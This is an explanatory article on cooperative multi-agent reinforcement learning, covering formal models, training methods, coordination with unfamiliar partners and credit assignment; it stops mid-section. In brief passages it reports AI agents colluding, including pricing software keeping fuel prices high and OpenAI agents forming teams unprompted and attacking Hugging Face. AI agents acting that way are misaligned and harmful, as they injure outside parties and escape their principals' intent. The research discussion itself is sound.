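# Deploying cooperative multi-agent learning in real systems: safety concerns, adequate evidence and failure detection

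## What cooperative learning algorithms are and what it means to deploy them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several decision-making programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. In its cooperative form, the agents work as a team, such as the traffic signals in one district or the solar inverters that keep the voltage steady on a local grid. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) traces the idea of planning for a whole team and then giving each member its part to the team decision theory of the 1950s. Most research since then has been done in simulators. Engineers have now begun to deploy these teams on roads and in commercial software, where mistakes affect people who had no part in the training.

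Reinforcement learning needs only one agent. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions, and training adjusts that network to increase the total reward over time. Designers usually give later rewards less weight by multiplying them by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Value-based methods estimate the total discounted reward to expect after each action and pick the action with the highest estimate. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly to raise the expected reward.

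### The formal models

In a team the agents act at the same time, and each sees only part of what is going on. The standard model for this is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In Amato's version it consists of:

- a set of n agents;
- a set of states s, each a full description of the environment at one moment, with probabilities for the starting state;
- a set of actions for each agent, where one action from every agent makes up a joint action **a** = (a₁, …, aₙ);
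- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after joint action **a** in state s;
- a reward function R(s, **a**), which returns one number for the whole team;
- a set of observations for each agent, with the probability of each observation;
- a horizon (the number of steps) or a discount factor γ.

No agent sees s. Each one has its own history hᵢ of past actions and observations, and its policy πᵢ gives a probability for every action in the light of that history. The joint policy π is the collection of these policies, and training looks for the one with the highest expected team reward:

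$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\Big],\qquad \pi(\mathbf{a}\mid\mathbf{h})=\prod_i \pi_i(a_i\mid h_i).$$

The product on the right makes the problem decentralised, because what agent 2 has seen can affect agent 1's choice only if it also appears in agent 1's history.

This restriction greatly reduces the number of possible policies. If four agents each have four actions and five possible observations, and remember only their last two observations, each agent has 25 possible memories and 4²⁵ deterministic policies, so the team has 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. A single controller that pooled all four views would choose among 256 joint actions for each of 390,625 joint memories, and the number of its possible policies has about 940,000 digits. Nearly all of those policies use information that a separated agent lacks, which is why, as Amato explains, engineers can rarely train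 one big controller and then split it among the agents. Finding the best joint policy for a Dec-POMDP is also far harder in the worst case than solving the single-agent problem, and practical algorithms are designed to find a good one instead.

*Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025) applies the model to a simulated three-by-three grid of streets, where each of the nine junctions is an agent. Each agent observes 64 numbers about nearby traffic and 15 about the signals at its own junction and the four around it. It then picks one of eight signal phases, so there are 8⁹, or about 134 million, possible joint actions at every step. Each junction receives a local reward based on the vehicles on its incoming roads. All the agents train on the team reward, which is the sum of the nine local rewards.

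If each junction had kept its own local reward, the same nine signals would have formed a stochastic game. A stochastic game has states, joint actions and transitions like those above, but each agent i has its own reward function Rᵢ and tries to increase its own total reward, Jᵢ, which still depends on what the other agents do. If all the reward functions are identical, the game is again a team problem. So whether a set of traffic signals counts as a team depends partly on which rewards the designer chooses to add up.

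### Training together, acting apart

Amato groups the algorithms by who has which information during training and execution. With central training and central execution, one controller sees everything and chooses every action, so it needs fast, reliable communication and must choose among the 134 million joint actions. With decentralised training, each agent learns alone from its own experience. The most common arrangement is centralised training with decentralised execution, in which training may use every agent's information but each agent in use sees only its own. Amato adds that nobody has formally defined the term, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, calls it a design principle rather than one algorithm. The extra information usually comes from a simulator, and whatever part of the system held it during training is absent at execution.

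Value decomposition is one way to use the principle. VDN (value decomposition networks) gives each agent its own estimate Qᵢ of how good an action is, and trains all the estimates together so that their sum matches the value of the joint action:

$$Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\approx\sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i).$$

After training, each agent picks the action with its highest Qᵢ. QMIX replaces the sum with a small mixing network whose weights cannot be negative, so raising one agent's estimate never lowers the team's. The agents' separate best choices therefore always form the joint action with the highest estimated team value. The mixing network is needed only during training.

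Many tasks, however, do not decompose this way. Suppose two warehouse robots meet at an aisle wide enough for one. If one goes and the other waits, the team scores 1. If both wait it scores 0, and if both go they collide and it scores −10. If the training data contain all four combinations equally often, the best-fitting sum puts waiting 5 points above going for each robot and rates "both wait" at 3, higher than any other combination, so both robots wait. QMIX cannot represent this task exactly either. Going is better than waiting if the other robot waits but worse if the other robot goes, and no function that only rises with each robot's own estimate can reproduce both orderings. QMIX may still arrive at estimates that send one robot through. According to Amato, the factorisation should generally fail where an agent's best action depends on what others do in the same step.

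Centralised critics avoid the decomposition. Each agent has an actor, which is its policy, and during training a critic estimates the value of the joint action from everyone's histories. In the basic version the gradient for agent i is

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\,\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)\,\big],$$

which makes an action more likely in proportion to how well the critic scores it. MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) adapts the idea to continuous actions, such as a steering angle or a battery's charging power. It asks which small change in this agent's action would most raise the critic's score, and moves the actor that way. Its original version trains a separate critic for each agent, because its designers also had competing agents in mind. Few people use MADDPG itself any more, Amato writes, but its centralised critic has spread widely.

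MAPPO, the multi-agent form of proximal policy optimisation, combines a centralised critic with a limit on how far one update can move a policy. It works from the advantage A, which measures how much better an action did than the critic expected from that situation, and from the ratio r between the action's probability under the new policy and under the old one. Each actor maximises

$$\min\big(r\,A,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

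With ε = 0.2, if an action had a probability of 0.50 and turned out well, raising its probability above 0.60 earns no further credit. Engineers like the method largely because it is stable and has few settings to tune.

Giving a critic more central information does not always make a better team. Amato reports that MAPPO and a variant whose agents estimate their advantages from local histories alone perform about equally well on the standard benchmarks, and that under mild assumptions centralised and decentralised critics are equivalent in theory. Central information can even bias a critic. In a classic test problem, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and agents can either open a door or listen for a noisy clue. A critic that uses only the true state already has the tiger's position, so its estimates give listening no value. Agents trained with it would learn to open a door without listening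 first. Giving the critic the agents' histories along with the state removes this bias. This is a reason for anyone assessing a deployed team to ask what information the critic had, since a policy can look decisive simply because its training never rewarded gathering information.

Designers who train teams of language models have moved away from centralised critics because such critics take a lot of compute and are unstable at that size. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) keeps the Dec-POMDP but trains with MAGRPO. MAGRPO runs the whole team several times, scores each run by the shared team return, and updates every agent according to how each run compared with the others in the batch.

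### One network for many agents

Parameter sharing means using one set of network weights for several agents. Every agent's experience then trains the same network, which speeds up learning and makes it easier to add agents. The agents can still behave differently because they observe different things, and designers can also give the network an index number identifying the agent it is controlling. An index might help in the aisle example, because two robots with the same deterministic policy, the same observations and no index will either both go or both wait. Sharing is most natural between agents with the same observations and actions, although Amato notes that it also works with mixed teams.

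Whether sharing a policy among agents helps depends on the task. *Stronger-MAS* (2025), which trained teams of language models on planning, coding and mathematics, found that some tasks favoured one shared policy and others a specialised policy for each role. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that sharing, though standard practice, can hurt performance when there are disturbances. Sharing also means that a flaw in the network is present in every agent that uses it, so adding more agents of the same kind gives little protection against it.

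### What "cooperative" refers to

The word has at least three meanings in this literature, and they come apart in practice.

"Cooperative" can describe the agents' objective. Agents are cooperative in this sense if they share a single reward, as in a Dec-POMDP. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), two agents that both want the same prize have symmetric goals, but they share an objective only if they win or lose it together.

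Centralised training with decentralised execution does not require agents to share a reward, although people often call it a cooperative approach. MADDPG, for example, was designed for rivals as well as teammates. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes speed-limit controllers that were trained with MAPPO and shared parameters, but that form a stochastic game in which each controller has its own reward. Agents can also learn from a common reward without any central information.

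Finally, "cooperative" can describe behaviour in which agents with different objectives find an arrangement that leaves them all better off. This is the main concern of the field known as cooperative AI, which includes work on opponent shaping, where an agent chooses actions for their effect on how another agent learns. Sellers that keep prices high together are cooperating in this sense, even without a common reward or training run. Good results under one meaning are therefore little evidence of good results under the others. For example, a team's high score on its shared reward is no evidence of how its members would treat another party's agent with different goals.

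### Four questions about a deployment

The evidence needed to deploy a policy outside the simulator depends first on whether the policy is frozen or still learning. If it is frozen, the policy that was tested is the one that will run in the field. A policy that keeps learning moves away from the version that was tested, and in a team each agent's updates also change the conditions that the others face. A language-model agent with fixed weights is a frozen policy in Dec-POMDP terms. Its behaviour can still shift as messages accumulate in its context, because they lengthen the history that the policy takes as input, and testers will have tried only a small fraction of such histories.

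A policy may control a system directly or only give advice. *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026) proposes an advisory design for traffic signals. A forecasting network predicts queues and waiting times, a language model turns the forecasts into recommendations, and fixed signal constraints filter every final action. The paper argues against letting the language model control the signals directly because its output is inconsistent and its response is slow. An advisory role reduces risk only to the extent that the person or rule downstream catches bad advice.

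It also matters who owns the other agents. Hammond and colleagues use "principal" for whoever an agent acts for. A single principal can train the whole team together, inspect every member and switch them all off. With several principals, nobody can assume that the agents trained together or have compatible goals. Finally, it matters who bears the harm, since it often falls on people who neither own the system nor agreed to it.

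In *Traffic-R1*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter language model to control traffic signals, using reinforcement learning in simulated traffic with expert guidance. Junctions coordinate by exchanging messages. The model now manages signals that affect more than 55,000 drivers a day. Average queues are over 5% shorter, and the operators' workload has halved. Because the system controls the signals itself, its errors affect drivers directly. The lighter workload is a benefit, but it presumably also means that people review fewer of the system's decisions.

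Power grids suit the multi-agent approach because they have many controllable devices spread over wide areas (*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Resources Allocation Optimization*, 2025). But agents trained separately can cause problems when they operate together, since the voltage at one point in a network depends partly on the loads next to it. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* (2025) reports that independently trained agents tend to charge or discharge their batteries harder than the network as a whole requires, or rely on spare storage capacity, because each has learned to keep its own voltage within limits alone. The French grid operator RTE has run open competitions for learning methods on a related task, rerouting power by switching lines. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) concludes that these methods still fail in a significant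 fraction of scenarios. One owner and frozen policies would make a grid easier to assess than most settings, but a control failure could still cut off customers' power.

Amazon's warehouses come close to the single-owner extreme. *DeepFleet* (2025) describes models trained on the movements of hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots to support coordination and planning across the fleet. The reported evaluation measures how well the models predict what the robots will do, not whether they raise a team reward. Accurate predictions of the fleet under its present controller do not show what would happen if those predictions were used to direct the robots.

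Teams of language-model agents are the newest and fastest-moving case. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained the orchestrator of its Kimi K2.5 model to create and direct up to 100 subagents. The reward combined the quality of the result with bonuses for working in parallel and for finishing, and the weights on the bonuses changed during training. *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, with tools for sending messages and shared objectives. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents divided themselves into teams without being prompted to, then attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. Such training is not confined to large companies. *Swarms, Flocks,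 Gangs* (kashif, mhassanch and colleagues, 2026) gives a recipe for teaching small models to communicate that costs about $50 to run.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent failures by whether the agents share an objective and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to act compatibly, like the two robots stuck at the aisle. Hammond and colleagues also produced it in a driving experiment. They fine-tuned one language model on an American rule, to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian rule, to pull over to the left. Either rule works when all drivers follow it, but the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning.

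In this scheme, conflict covers any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Hammond and colleagues cite a test in which 15 language models shared fisheries, pastures or the right to pollute. Even the most advanced models in 2024 sustained the resource in only 54% of runs. Collusion is cooperation that someone has good reason to oppose, usually at a third party's expense. After German petrol stations adopted adaptive pricing software, margins rose by 28% in places with two competing stations, which strongly suggests that the programs had learned to keep prices up.

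The distinction affects what to expect from better models. Hammond and colleagues think that miscoordination will tend to shrink as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. Conflict and collusion come from the agents' goals, so greater ability may make them worse. A team that works together well on the wrong thing fits these categories less neatly. Hammond and colleagues extend the term "collusion" to include agents whose interests match but whose cooperation is undesirable. The attack on Hugging Face seems to belong there, since the agents coordinated very effectively and would have scored well on a test of teamwork alone.

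## Dependence on the partners met in training

Agents that train together can score well through habits that make sense only within their team. Many tasks have several solutions that earn the same team reward, provided all the agents choose the same one, as when a country decides which side of the road to drive on. Early in training, chance differences tilt the agents toward one solution. The agents then strengthen this tendency by adapting to each other, until the whole team depends on that solution. A second run of the same program, started from different random numbers, may settle on another. *ConventionPlay* (2026) calls such a habit a convention, meaning a feature of two agents' joint behaviour that is enough for them to know in order to coordinate.

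### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to a game with ten levers. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one lever. If they pull the same one, they receive its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers pay 1.0 and the tenth pays 0.9.

Agents that train together settle on one of the nine levers worth 1.0 and score 1.0 every time. The rules don't distinguish between those nine, so each training run is equally likely to settle on any of them. Two agents from different runs therefore choose the same lever about one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is the only one that agents who haven't trained together could both single out from the rules, and agents that reason this way score 0.9. Training that maximises the team's own score will never lead agents to choose that lever, because 0.9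 is less than 1.0.

Even the 0.9 lever is safe with only some strangers, and the best choice depends on how their designers trained them. Suppose the stranger pulls the 0.9 lever with probability p and otherwise picks evenly among the other nine levers. Pulling the 0.9 lever then earns 0.9p on average, and pulling any other earns (1 − p)/9, so the 0.9 lever is better if p is above about 11%. A stranger from ordinary team training has p = 0, so pulling the 0.9 lever with it earns nothing.

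Researchers measure the problem by comparing self-play, in which agents play with the partners they trained with, and cross-play, in which they play with partners from other runs. For S training runs of a two-player game, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the two averages as

$$\mathrm{SP}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_i J(\pi_i^1,\pi_i^2),\qquad \mathrm{XP}=\frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} J(\pi_i^1,\pi_j^2),$$

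where J is the expected team reward when player 1 comes from run i and player 2 from run j. The gap between them is 0.89 in the lever game. A small gap is good news only if both scores are high, since agents that always fail have no gap either.

### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

In zero-shot coordination, agents from separate designers meet for the first time and have no time to adjust their policies. In Hu and colleagues' framing, the designers may agree beforehand on a learning algorithm, but not on the strategies it produces. Their example is cars from several manufacturers meeting in unfamiliar traffic.

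Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of joining an unfamiliar team, such as a robot joining a football side. The teammates may be people or agents produced by any algorithm, and the newcomer usually tries to learn about them as it plays. In *ReCollab* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025), a language model classifies a new teammate by type from a short record of its behaviour, using similar past records as examples.

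In the strict sense, a good zero-shot result covers only partners trained with the same algorithm. Many papers now use "zero-shot" more loosely, for any first meeting with a person, so it is worth checking who the test partners were. When systems from several vendors share a road or warehouse, they face the ad hoc teamwork problem unless the vendors have agreed on an algorithm.

### The founding experiments

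Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They use a limited supply of hints about colour or number to try to lay down five coloured stacks in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Three mistakes end the game. In 2020 Hu and colleagues trained 12 models with the strongest learning method of the time, using four network designs and three random starts for each. The models averaged 23.97 points with their own training partners and 2.52 when paired with one another. In one pairing, an agent used a colour hint to tell its partner to discard the first card, and the partner took it as an instruction to play the second.

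Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, had already found this problem with human partners. They built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks earn points by making and delivering onion soup. Agents that had trained only with themselves, or in an evolving population of similar agents, did much worse with a model of a human player than with their usual partners. They then paired agents with 60 people recruited online. An agent that had trained with a different human model scored highest in three of the five kitchen layouts tested and roughly tied for best in the other two.

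The failures were easy to see. In one kitchen the self-trained agent used only the top pot, and stood waiting while the person filled the bottom one. In another it would walk only one way round a ring, and kept colliding with people until they gave way. People learned to work around these habits, which probably narrowed the difference between the agents. A tester who looks only at the final score could credit the agent with an adjustment that the person made.

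*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) later showed that these results mixed two different faults. An agent can fail because its partner follows another convention, or because the partner leads it into situations that never came up in training, even though no convention is at stake. To separate the two, Gessler and colleagues collected situations from games between separately trained agents and used them as starting points for further training, in which each agent still practised only with itself. In a kitchen where neither cook can finish a dish alone, the average cross-play score rose from 138 to 193, close to the self-play score of 200. In a larger kitchen it rose from 59 to 140. Much of the original gap was therefore due to a lack of varied experience, which Carroll and colleagues had raised as a possibility but thought unlikely.

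Gessler and colleagues then designed kitchens in which conventions matter because only one cook can see the recipe. In one of these, the cooks must work out a code during the game by noticing which deliveries succeed. Self-trained agents averaged 145 points with the partners they trained with and −81 with unfamiliar partners. Varying the starting points raised the average with unfamiliar partners only to −55.

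### The remedies and their assumptions

Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed, removes conventions that rest on arbitrary labels. The designer first lists the symmetries of the task, which are the ways of relabelling its states and actions that change nothing of importance. In Hanabi these are the permutations of the five colours. At the start of each training game, every agent receives its own random relabelling, so that one agent's "red" may be another's "blue". The agents then train as usual. Formally, they maximise

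$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\big],$$

where φ is a relabelling drawn at random. In the lever game, relabelling shuffles the nine equal levers, so a favourite among them matches the partner's only one time in nine. The 0.9 lever stays where it is, and the agents learn to pull it.

The Hanabi agents trained with other-play and an extra task averaged 22.07 in cross-play and still scored 24.06 with their own partners. Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play with two bots. The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with a self-play bot. The self-play bot had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random initialization, which gave little indication of how badly it would do with people.

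Other-play assumes that the designer knows the symmetries and that future partners have trained in a compatible way. Gessler and colleagues point out that in Overcooked the symmetries differ between kitchen layouts. Some codes also still work after the relabelling. One of the Hanabi agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling the colours does not change that meaning.

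A simpler way to train compatible agents is to reward randomness. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) proves that with a large enough bonus for varied choices, training converges to the same joint policy from any starting point. The proof covers policies stored as tables rather than neural networks, but experiments with networks set a new record for cross-play in Hanabi. In some tasks, however, the policy that all runs converge to is not the best one.

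Designers can prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners by training it with a diverse population. In the standard version, fictitious co-play, the designer trains several agents separately and saves copies from early, middle and late in their training. The early copies stand in for less skilled partners. The designer then freezes all the copies and trains a new agent to do well with partners drawn from them.

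This assumes that future partners will resemble someone in the collection. A population of self-trained lever players, for example, would contain no player who pulls the 0.9 lever. A person may also want something that no member of the population ever wanted. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an experiment in which a person set out to cook tomato soup and the population-trained agent spoiled it by adding onions. One typical human style is not enough either, because the 25 people tested in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) followed several conventions.

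Varying the training environment as well as the partners helps considerably. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a population of agents across many generated kitchens, then trained a new agent with that population, again across many kitchens. The new agent was tested with 73 people in two kitchens it had not trained in. It scored higher than agents from five earlier methods, most of which had trained in those two kitchens.

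Models of human partners are built from recordings. Carroll and colleagues used 12 to 17 games between people for each kitchen. They trained one network on half of the data to predict the players' moves, then trained the agent with that network as its partner in the simulator. They tested the agent with a second network, trained on the other half. The method assumes that future users will behave like the recorded ones and will not change as they get used to the agent. It also needs an accurate model, and the agent did less well in the two kitchens where the human model was poor.

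*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) compared the remedies in Hanabi. It paired other agents with human proxies built from more than 100,000 two-player and 46,000 three-player games.

| Agent paired with the human proxies | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | not tested |
| Trained with a human model, few recordings | 19.41 | 11.89 |
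| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Self-play only | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with human conventions in its prompt | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| Human proxies with each other | 22.76 | 20.86 |

A lost game scores zero here, whereas Hu and colleagues kept the points earned before the loss, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. Off-belief learning, the best of the two-player methods, uses no human data. It trains agents to interpret earlier moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, so hints carry only their literal meaning and agents have no basis for developing private codes. Training on the full collection of recordings raised the human-model method's two-player score to 22.59. The population method did poorly despite having 144 frozen partners, which suggests that a large number of partners does not by itself provide the right kind of variety.

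### Language models as partners

Language models may share conventions from the start because they learn from much the same text, and there is some evidence for this. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested 17 models in Hanabi and found that a mixed pair reliably scored between what its weaker and stronger members scored with their own copies. When separately trained reinforcement learning agents are paired, they often score far worse than either does with its own copies.

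The advantage disappears in a longer, more open task. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi et al., 2026) tested teams of three in a survival game with mining, building and combat. Some rewards required agents to act simultaneously or to finish what another had begun. All six mixed teams earned less of this coordination reward than the same models did in single-model teams, by 3.3 percentage points on average. A team of Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Gemma models earned 5.0% of the maximum, although even the weakest of the three earned 8.8% in a team of its own copies. Reassigning roles raised the mixed team's share to 8.6%. The all-Gemini team's share fell from 17.5% to 5.3% without messages between agents.

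Even copies of the same model can fail to coordinate. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) gave two agents the same maze with different squares hidden and required them to agree on every move. Nearly all of the 32 models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, the first gave positions as row and column, and the second read them as column and row. The mix-up did not show at first because the start and finish lay on the diagonal, where both readings give the same square. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that copies of a model do well when both should choose the same action, but badly when they have to take different roles, like the two robots at the narrow aisle.

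In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), language models wrote policies as computer code. Policies written independently worked together clearly worse than each did with a copy of itself. Neither a more capable model nor more reasoning reliably helped, although Hammond and colleagues had expected miscoordination to shrink as agents become more capable.

### From team score to competence with strangers

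A developer might argue that a team with high scores in training will also work well with new partners. The argument needs four premises:

1. A high team score shows that each agent is good at its part.
2. An agent that is good at its part will stay good in the situations that a new partner creates.
3. The new partner will understand the agent's actions and respond as the agent expects.
4. If the two do misunderstand each other, a competent partner will put things right.

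The team score measures the joint policy, so it doesn't show whether one member does most of the work. Carroll and colleagues saw this imbalance in a simulated kitchen where training had gone badly and the agent left the hard tasks to the human model. Testing each agent with weaker partners would show which agents rely on their partners in this way.

Skill in familiar situations does not reliably carry over to unfamiliar ones either. In the simplest Overcooked kitchen, separately trained agents score 257 points together, compared with 259 with their own partners. Yet Gessler and colleagues found that several published agents stalled there when a person left plates on several counters, although the agents had every skill needed to make more soup. Some stood in a corner, and others repeatedly picked up and put down the same onion.

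The Hanabi results refute the premise about understanding, since agents that scored 24 with their own partners scored 2.5 with unfamiliar partners of equal skill. Competent partners can repair some misunderstandings, as people did in Overcooked. But a frozen policy can adjust only in ways it learned in training, and even a strong language model may not make up for a weak partner. Davidson and colleagues paired OpenAI's o3 with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini and let o3 refuse bad moves. The pair still scored lower than two copies of o3, with 0.77 out of 1 when o3 started the conversation and 0.62 when the smaller model did, partly because o3 copied its partner's vaguer style.

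The conclusion can still be true of a particular system. In one Overcooked kitchen, agents averaged 278 points in both self-play and cross-play, probably because there are few good ways to work in it. A fleet with one owner and a single frozen policy may also never encounter an unfamiliar partner. The developer needs evidence that one of these conditions holds, which the training score does not provide.

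### What a held-out partner test must contain

A held-out partner is one that played no part in training the agent or in choosing which version to release. Keeping partners held out requires limits on testing, because developers who can test repeatedly will tune their agents to the test. To prevent this, Dizdarević and colleagues keep their human proxies on a private server, and entrants register in advance for a single run of 1,000 games.

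*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) tests its agent with each of 12 held-out partners in both roles, since the two cooks may see different things. It also uses Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games with its own test partners. In a mining game, these are a cooperator, a defector and a mixture of the two. The defector partly tests how the agent handles hostile teammates.

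Agents need separate tests with new partners and in new surroundings, as well as a test that combines the two. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) includes all three. In a foraging task, Zhang, Liang and colleagues found that agents trained in many surroundings but only with themselves did well in new surroundings and less well with new partners. When both were new, these agents scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners. Larger teams add more combinations to test. In *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents*, Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested groups of up to five cooks, in which members of a trained subteam had to coordinate with each other and with a group of strangers.

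For a real deployment, the list of partners should include software versions. Old and new versions of a policy will often work side by side during an update, and the Hanabi results suggest that even retraining with the same program can produce a policy incompatible with the old one. Three versions in two roles make nine ordered pairings, and an update could break the six that combine different versions.

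Human test partners should cover the range of skill expected in use. The Hanabi proxies are based on games by strong players who followed a published set of conventions, so a good score with the proxies is weak evidence that an agent will play well with beginners. Copies of an agent saved early in training can stand in for unskilled partners in a first round of tests, but a half-trained network does not make the same mistakes as a tired or inexperienced person. Testers should also report each person's first games separately, because the person has not yet learned the agent's habits.

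Testing whether agents can work with other vendors' agents requires more than partners trained from new random seeds. Wolski and colleagues trained other-play agents with 11 variants of the same code in Yokai, a memory-based card game. Agents from different variants averaged 4.85 points together, compared with 4.89 for separately trained agents from the same variant. This is reassuring for vendors who share an algorithm, but it covers only one game and one method. The evidence is worse for vendors who use different algorithms. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) paired agents with partners trained by other methods, and most methods' scores dropped sharply. Evaluations should report results for every pairing as well as the average, because an average can hide a split between pairs that work and pairs that fail. For instance, other-play's two-player average with the human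 proxies was 13.91, but its median was 19.

Finally, the test should replace partners in the middle of a task, as happens when a robot's battery runs out or an operator's shift ends. Davidson and colleagues let two weak language models begin a maze, then swapped in o3 for one of them after two, four, six or eight turns. The later o3 arrived, the less it could recover. When o3 started the task, a single opening message that fixed the coordinates substantially improved the weaker models' results. In these trials the newcomer could read the whole conversation. A replacement robot may have no such record, while the agent that stays still has a history of its old partner's behaviour and may go on expecting it. A thorough test would therefore make the swap at several points, both with and without giving the newcomer a record of the task so far.

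## Faults in a shared reward and how they spread through a team

Even a team whose agents never work with unfamiliar partners can go wrong because of the reward it trained on. Every agent receives the full shared reward, whatever it did. Working out how much each agent contributed is called the credit assignment problem. A single agent faces a version of this problem, because a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) points out that training a team also requires dividing the credit among its members.

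The difference reward does this by asking what would have happened if one agent had done something unremarkable instead. Let z stand for everything the agents did and G(z) for the team reward. Agent i's difference reward is

$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i}, c_i),$$

where z₋ᵢ is what the other agents did and cᵢ is a default action for agent i, such as standing still. Suppose three warehouse robots deliver ten parcels. With the first robot parked they would have delivered four, with the second parked six, and with the third parked eleven, because the third robot blocks an aisle. The team reward gives each robot 10, while the difference rewards are 6, 4 and −1. The subtracted term does not depend on what agent i actually did, so any change of action that raises Dᵢ raises the team reward by the same amount.

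To calculate a difference reward, the trainer needs to know what would have happened without the agent's contribution, which means rerunning a simulator or estimating the answer. COMA, an algorithm from 2018, estimates it with a centralised critic, using the agent's average behaviour as the default for comparison. Difference rewards also undervalue spare capacity. If either of two robots could have delivered a parcel, removing one wouldn't lower the team's reward, so both score zero. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, would give each robot half the credit. It averages what an agent adds over every order in which the team could have assembled. The number of possible subteams doubles with each extra agent, so designers of large teams have to approximate the value.

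### The climbing game

Even with exact credit assignment, agents fail to find some good joint actions. Claus and Boutilier showed why in 1998 with the climbing game, in which two agents each choose one of three actions and both receive the payoff in the table.

| | Partner: first | Partner: second | Partner: third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First action** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Second action** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
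| **Third action** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11, when both agents choose their first action. But early in training, the partner acts more or less at random. The learner's rows then average −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7, so it settles on the safe third row. The partner's third column also has the best average, so it settles there too, and the pair earns 5. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this relative overgeneralization, in which agents underestimate an action because it brings low rewards when their partners fail to match it.

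If the agents keep learning, the first can raise the team's payoff to 6 by switching to its second action, and the partner can then raise it to 7 by doing the same. They get stuck there because if either agent tried its first action alone, the payoff would fall from 7 to −30. If the partner splits its remaining choices evenly between its other actions, the first action becomes the best reply only once the partner chooses it more than about 61% of the time.

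The difference reward does not help here, because it subtracts the same amount from all three rows and leaves their order unchanged. A centralised critic can value the best pair correctly, but *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that on average it pushes each agent's policy in the same direction as a separate critic would. Choosing the best joint action directly requires the team to have tried it. In the simulated hunts of *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026), this approach helped the predators on a five-by-five grid with faster prey but slowed them on an eight-by-eight grid, where many joint actions went untried and the untried ones looked best.

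A tester can't tell from a steady score of 7 that 11 was available. Settling for less is not always a fault, though. If partners choose the second action by mistake more than one time in six, a team aiming for 11 earns less on average than a team that stays with the third actions.

### Agents that contribute little

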